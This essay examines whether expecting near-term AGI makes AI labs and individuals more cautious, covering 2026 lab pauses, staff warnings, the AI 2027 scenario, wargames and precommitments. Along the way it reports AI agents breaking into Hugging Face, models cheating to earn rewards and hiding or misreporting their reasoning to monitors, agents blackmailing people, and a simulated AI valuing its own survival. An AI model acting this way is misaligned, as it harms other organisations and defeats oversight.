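Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He writes that models are becoming better than any human at breaking into computer systems, and that people will train some of them to do harm. Other agents will pursue their own aims, and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. Defenders will therefore need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new forms of protection. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

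The argument supports less speed than it first seems to. Defenders need models that are strong relative to the attackers', so they could manage with weaker ones if every lab slowed down. Pachocki also writes that there is a narrow window in which to tighten security using the best models already available. That is a reason to give defenders access to existing models, not to train new ones. A lab that trains a stronger model for defence also creates a new threat. But if even one capable developer refuses to slow down, or if someone steals a model, defenders will want a head start.

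A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu argued that Pachocki's defence argument cancels his appeal for restraint, because a company that says it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down can only act on the first claim. It also objected to his plan to have an automated AI researcher work on alignment. Pachocki admits that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it, so OpenAI, it argued, would be relying on a system it doesn't understand to learn how to understand such systems. The commentary conceded that scientists have used tools before they understood them. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian response, complained that OpenAI was building the problem and then offering itself as the solution.

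The Huxiu commentary also urged China to keep to its own pace, arguing that a country already behind will never catch up if it slows down. This gives Pachocki's argument some unintended support, because the case for defence is strongest when some developers won't slow down. American officials say much the same about China. Two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

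### Near, dangerous, both or neither

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AGI is near" and "AGI is dangerous" as a single belief, when a person can feel either without the other.

Coxon felt both. Parekh quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him denying that such warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that, if anything, executives toned down for the press the fears he heard them express in private. He left the industry, while Drake Thomas has stayed at Anthropic, although he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40% (he says his numbers change from day to day). According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Thomas responded by signing the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier".

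Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who announced the arrival of AGI after Astra's release, doesn't seem to feel much danger. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* says that he dismissed the insiders' fears as a distraction, although he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models proved unsafe. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so this view is good for his business, but someone who holds it sincerely will see delay mostly as a waste.

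Joe Carlsmith in 2021 is close to an example of someone who felt that AI was dangerous but not that it was near. In his report, he took the risk of catastrophe seriously but considered a period that ran to 2070. Someone who expects a danger over decades has good reason to fund research but little reason to halt a training run this month.

People can also worry about AI without any particular view about AGI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected when people called OpenAI's agents "rogue" after their July break-in at Hugging Face. She pointed instead to faulty rewards on a task OpenAI had given the models. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that few people understand the limits of sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed test environment). An engineer who agreed with her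 would want much better security, whatever they expected to happen by 2030.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has long seen no reason to slow down for AGI or to race towards it. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2025 he called AGI overhyped.

Among people who feel both, how much caution they want depends on how far beyond human ability they expect AI to go. Dean Ball of OpenAI expects AI to transform society but thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". thezvi calls him "AGI pilled" but not "ASI pilled", meaning he expects human-level AI but not the kind of superintelligence that others fear. thezvi argues that moderate prudence probably won't be enough if Ball is wrong about superintelligence.

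Even people who favor caution can want progress that would look reckless to an outsider. Ball signed the letter, but he says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI improving much faster than it does today. Samuel Hammond, who also supports pacing, expected self-improving AI to bring a leap as big as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such leaps had been taking three to six months. Someone who expects progress that fast can call for a slowdown and still feel the AGI more strongly than the people who oppose one.

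### July to November 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 provide a rough test of whether feeling that advanced AI is imminent makes people more cautious. In July, the month of the break-in at Hugging Face, lab employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but asked only for the means to slow down later.

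After the break-in became public, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast, according to a New York Times report, carried by The Irish Times, that cites nine people. The Rundown AI reports that by late August OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

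Aidan Clark's first doubts about OpenAI's pace became public around the time of Pachocki's essay. Coxon resigned two days after the essay. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed him. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

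Some restraint continued into November. On the 18th, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to the company's safety standards, Inc. Russia reports. Anthropic delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In an essay on the 22nd, Pachocki proposed shared limits for all the labs, with progress beyond them depending on how well the labs understood their models' behaviour. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, in a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

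Two days later Axios published Mills's report that staff at both companies thought their best unreleased models were unsafe to release. The sources' reasons were that models that learned from rewards were getting better at cheating to earn them, and that some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Some staff thought better techniques could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources weren't a random sample, so we can't tell from the report what share of the staff agreed.

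### Feeling, evidence or pressure?

Strong feelings about AI predated July. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described warnings and resignations at both companies in February. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in April, hours after a man attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". OpenAI's known training pauses came later, after its agents had broken into another company.

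Some of the apparent rise in alarm may have come from people voicing concerns they already had. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues about Coxon's post, according to The Irish Times. Another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of sounding alarmist.

The August pause is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders feel the AGI, because what the company had just learned explains it better. The break-in was a concrete failure, and the investigation found that OpenAI had also spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Pausing that kind of training was a direct response to both failures. Almost any company whose software had broken into another firm's computers would stop to find out why, even if nobody there had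 ever thought about AGI.

Coxon's resignation is harder to explain by evidence alone. He said incidents such as the break-in had increased his fear that companies couldn't control their models, but he called the decision itself "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that "eventually kind of snapped". Thousands of his colleagues heard about the same incidents and stayed. Evidence and emotion seem to have combined to make him leave, as one would expect if feelings affect how much evidence a person needs before acting.

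Outside pressure is hard to rule out in August, when Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause and reminding them of their earlier promises to do so. In September, politicians seem mostly to have been reacting to what lab employees had said. The Treasury secretary was meanwhile arguing against a pause. But executives were also under pressure from their own staff, who were urging them to stop until they had proper safeguards, according to six people who spoke to the Times. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but he had warned about AI for years and could have written it without that prompt.

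A cleaner test would need a lab that slowed down without being prompted by an incident, a hostile letter from a senator or a staff revolt. Anthropic's decision to delay training for security reasons may be the closest example, but the public account is too brief to show what led to it.

### The launches went on

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki urged "extreme caution". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI published figures showing how much research its agents were doing, and Constantin set the two side by side. OpenAI did slow down in one respect, pausing subscriptions to its $200 plan, but it did so because demand for Astra was so high, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*.

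Sanders had quoted OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" of a model that reached the critical level until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI did limit Astra's release and add precautions, so whether it kept its word depends on whether those precautions were strong enough. OpenAI's own framework leaves that decision to the company's leaders. The Rundown AI found a similar weakness in Pachocki's call for restraint, because he didn't specify what would make a lab stop, what would allow it to start again or who would decide. Amodei's call was also open to interpretation, since he said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

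The conviction that self-improving AI is near was also attracting new builders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that investors put $650 million into a lab called Recursive Superintelligence, and that a smaller company with similar aims raised $50 million. Some of these investors may worry about the danger, but they evidently don't see building less as the answer.

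OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public when their employees spoke out in September, and Anthropic's shares were trading by late November, as IBTimes UK notes. Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of, so the phrase is weak evidence of how strongly anyone at Anthropic feels. Going public matters more for its effect on incentives, because a company with public shareholders will find it harder to explain why it is holding back its best product.

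Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accused technology companies of lobbying against what they say in public, could point to Brockman as a recent example. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Bores was one of those candidates, so he had a grievance. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, the New York Times reported at the end of September that, after a backlash, Brockman would not give the rest of the money. He had made the promise about a year earlier, personally and not for the company. The promise is still awkward for the idea that feeling the AGI makes people careful, because few executives have said more plainly that they feel it.

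### Would anyone follow?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks the labs' call for everyone to slow down together asks too little of each of them. He said in August that it wasn't rational for anyone at a frontier lab to do research that makes models more capable. His reason, quoted by thezvi, was that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Irving argued that the danger is great enough that one lab's decision to stop would make it easier for the others to stop too. He preferred an industry agreement, a federal law or a treaty, but thought there might not be time for them.

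The invented race shows how much depends on this. If the rival also slowed down, its chance of causing a disaster might fall from 20% to 10%. With each lab equally likely to be first, the overall risk would then be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10%, or 7.5%. Suppose the first lab decides to be careful and thinks there is a chance *s* that its rival will follow. Being careful is the safer choice if:

*s* × 7.5% + (1 − *s*) × 15.5% < 14%

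This holds whenever *s* is more than about 19%, so the lab's leaders don't have to trust the rival much or be confident that it will follow. Doubling every estimate of disaster would leave the 19% unchanged, so being more afraid is not enough to make slowing down the better choice. But an incident that frightens both labs could raise *s*, which may be why Irving thought the case for stopping alone was stronger after that summer's events.

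thezvi didn't yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than two weeks before. Altman's offer in September was to slow down *alongside* rival labs, which would leave OpenAI free to carry on if they refused. Anthropic went a little further in November, when a spokesperson said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

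## Can the gap be closed on purpose, and should it be?

People can deliberately make a forecast feel more real by writing stories about it, acting it out, or spending time with the strongest AI models. But some of these methods would probably make a false forecast feel more real too, so anyone who uses them should first decide on other grounds how likely AGI is. Written commitments can partly substitute for the feeling, but people still have to want to keep them.

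### A story with dates in it

The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that gave Ross Douthat his two hours of dark thoughts. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and surpass people at everything during 2027. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party "is starting to feel the AGI" in mid-2026, and China's leader responds by nationalising AI research.

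The team chose dates and details because claims about the future are often too vague to check. They also thought that filling in the whole picture would reveal questions they had missed. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possibility that nobody on the team had thought of until it came up in the war games they played while writing. Some players asked their superhuman AI to build a reliable lie detector. Two countries could then police a treaty by questioning both leaderships every day. But the president also used the lie detector to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

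The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging, said in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) that he also hoped it would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed. He suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 during the project, and others on the team had later medians. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

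A reader who came away feeling that AGI was due in 2027 therefore felt surer of the date than the team was. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary hosted by MIRI, an AI risk research institute, predicted a backlash from people who took the date as a firm forecast. Missed dates can also lead people to ignore the next forecast, as false alarms do.

Writers can't control what readers do with the feeling either. Kokotajlo told Sun he worried that companies would cite the story to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety. According to a critique quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, people broadly take the story as a warning about competition with China.

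### Playing the president

A tabletop exercise makes players work through decisions that a reader could skim, such as what the president should do. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, describes joining a dozen people to play out the world of *AI 2027*. One played the American president and another played the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would value its own survival over doing right by humanity.

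The organisers had fixed the speed of AI progress in advance to match *AI 2027*. Players could learn something about how people might behave if AI improved that fast, but not whether it will, so playing gave them no good reason to shorten their timelines.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a similar game, Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours between 2020 and 2024. Players represent governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, although many players already knew about the dangers.

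Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) took the project as support for fears that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. That conclusion may be too strong, because nobody dies in the game and players want to win, and real companies did delay models in 2026. But the game is evidence against the hope that acting out the arrival of AGI makes people careful.

The three senior facilitators, who also wrote the paper, had more of this practice than almost anyone. They say the games made the uncertainty "more visceral", but that it is "often still difficult to accept the implications" of progress continuing at its recent pace or faster, as it does in their game. When a company released a strikingly capable product with little warning, they were unprepared for their gut reactions and had to reason their way to new plans. Three people's recollections are weak evidence, but they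 suggest that much of the gap can remain even after years of rehearsal.

Measurements of the players would be better evidence. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, says players answer surveys before and after playing and that publications will follow. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still listed that evaluation as forthcoming. A good evaluation would also survey players a month later, because a survey right after the game might only capture a short-lived reaction. It would ask about the biggest uncertainties in their plans before anyone mentioned AI.

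Some organisers want people to feel a jolt. The fundraising page for Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*, a documentary about AI wargames, promises to make AI's hardest decisions "feel real". The think tank RAND runs exercises in which participants play senior American security officials and practise a more useful skill. In *Infinite Potential*, they had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, which an official can get better at without feeling anything about AGI.

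### Watching it work

A demonstration, unlike a story, gives the audience some evidence about what AI can do now, but the presenter chooses what to show. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a presenter who records ten attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one success to show. Viewers can account for this by asking how many attempts there were, or by bringing a task of their own.

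Regular use of the strongest models on one's own work avoids this problem, because the user picks the tasks and sees the failures. It also gives people the first-hand experience they seem to need before they expect something. The engineer with the 69% forecast could get a sense of the pace by listing ten tasks that today's model can't do and retrying them with every new release. If she wrote down beforehand how many she expected to succeed, she would also have a record of how accurate her hunches are. She should time some of the work too, since the programmers in METR's first trial felt faster while AI was slowing them down. These exercises would teach her what AI can do in software, but very little about what it can do in hospitals.

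### Imagining that Carter wins

Experiments on imagination show why the forecast should come before the imagining. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although the exercise gave neither group any new information about the voters.

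In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only pictured it. If that holds for AI, the research published alongside *AI 2027* may persuade readers less than the story does.

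Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found that more frequent things are generally easier to recall, so the habit is often sensible. It fails when something comes to mind easily for another reason, such as having just read a gripping story about it.

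Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later than those who had only received information about it. So imagination can change what people do, which is what supporters of scenarios hope for, but companies can use the same effect to sell products.

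The effect can grow with repetition. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. The students spent 12.5 seconds imagining a positive, negative or neutral event for each combination. The next day they imagined some of the events once and others four times, and rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating for negative events from 2.27 to 2.77 and for positive events from 2.47 to 2.81. Neutral events went from 2.66 to 2.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the combinations were random, repetition can't have given the students any new evidence.

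These were small changes in judgements about everyday life, and people who have thought about AGI for years may be harder to influence. Suppose the engineer's considered forecast is a 69% chance of AGI by 2032, but she feels as though the chance is 5%. A vivid scenario might raise the probability she feels, but nothing would make it stop at 69%. The same scenario would raise her neighbour's just as much, even if his considered forecast was 2% and already matched what he felt.

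Anyone who pictures AGI arriving should therefore also picture it not arriving. In workshops that Kokotajlo described to Sun, participants spent three hours writing their own scenarios, then taped them to a wall from fastest to slowest. That seems much safer than reading one good story. Slow scenarios are probably duller to write, though, and when Kokotajlo's team held a public contest, only about 15 people entered and most of the entries were poor.

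### Five steps at 80%

Detail creates a related trap. Suppose a story about AGI needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A sixth step with the same odds would lower the overall probability to 26%. Kokotajlo accepts this about his own scenario: "The more claims you add on, the less likely it gets." Yet each added claim can make the story easier to picture and so feel more plausible. The people who overpaid for terrorism cover on their flights made the same kind of mistake.

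The 33% depends on what the 80% means. If 80% is the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*, the chance that all the steps happen is 33%, whether or not they are independent. If 80% is the chance of each step taken alone, the chance that all of them happen could be as high as 80%, if the steps all happen or fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one step fails in every scenario.

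Readers can also make the opposite mistake and decide that AGI is unlikely because one detailed story about it is unlikely. Suppose there were eight mutually exclusive routes to AGI by 2032, each with an 8% chance. Their combined chance would be 64%, even though each story would probably turn out false. The engineer's forecast covers all the routes together, but she can only picture them one at a time.

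### Deciding in advance

The engineer could instead make her actions depend less on her feelings. She might write, "If an AI system completes a month-long software project unaided in an independent test, I will start looking for other work within 60 days." This plan specifies a measurable capability, a response and a deadline. She would be deciding while calm, and the trigger would stay the same even if each new advance soon seemed ordinary. It also would not have changed each time Nikola Jurkovic revised his forecast, as a plan built around a date would have.

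Companies have made such commitments too, but the main weakness of these is that the company can drop them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

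There is a reasonable defence of the change. Pausing alone may hand the lead to a more reckless rival, and a company that no longer means to keep a promise should say so openly. But Anthropic had made this promise to itself, so it could rewrite it. A company has the most reason to withdraw such a promise when keeping it becomes hard, which is also when the promise is most useful.

It can also be hard to tell when a pledge should take effect. A pledge to act when a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have taken effect in September 2026 under only one of the two set-ups used to test GPT-6 Astra. A company's own account can also mislead, as METR found with Anthropic's August risk report. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* found that a government relying on a developer's account of its model could not assess the risk with confidence.

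A commitment is therefore stronger if an outsider measures whether its trigger has been met and the person or company that made it can't cancel it alone. A law or a contract could bind a company in this way. The engineer could give $1,000 to a friend, who would donate it to a cause the engineer dislikes if the engineer ignored her own trigger.

Even then, someone has to care enough to write the commitment and accept the penalty. A pledge also isn't always necessary. Months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed part of a model's training for security reasons.

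### Should anyone try to feel it?

The best reason to try to close the gap is that a forecast does no good if it never comes to mind. Someone who gives AGI a 69% chance and leaves it out of every long-term plan has wasted whatever thought went into the number. Trying can also show people what they really believe, as Joe Carlsmith found when he pictured himself in front of the machine. If the engineer wrote a year-by-year account of her life to 2032 and couldn't take the AGI parts seriously, the idea might just be unfamiliar, or she might have found a doubt she hadn't included in her 69% estimate.

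Making feelings proportionate to beliefs is a weaker reason to close the gap. Nobody knows how much emotion a 69% chance warrants, and the imagination experiments suggest that the methods for producing that emotion also distort judgement. The emotion can be a strain, too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they sometimes struggle to reconcile their visceral experience of rapid progress with their daily lives, and lab employees who already work 80 hours a week have even less capacity to cope with this.

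Companies should be especially wary of encouraging the feeling in their staff. Jan Leike could tell his colleagues to feel the AGI because he was leaving. If a manager said it, people who wanted a promotion would say they felt it whether or not they did, and their colleagues might mistake those reports for evidence about AI. Even employees who sincerely felt it might respond by racing to build AGI.

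It makes more sense to try to remember the forecast first, and to stir up emotion only if remembering it changes nothing. The engineer could add a question to any plan that runs past 2030 about what she would do differently if AGI arrived first. Once her plans reflect her forecast, a more vivid picture may only make her lose sleep. The woman whose office was closing could have saved her money with a note on the parking permit renewal form, without dreading December.
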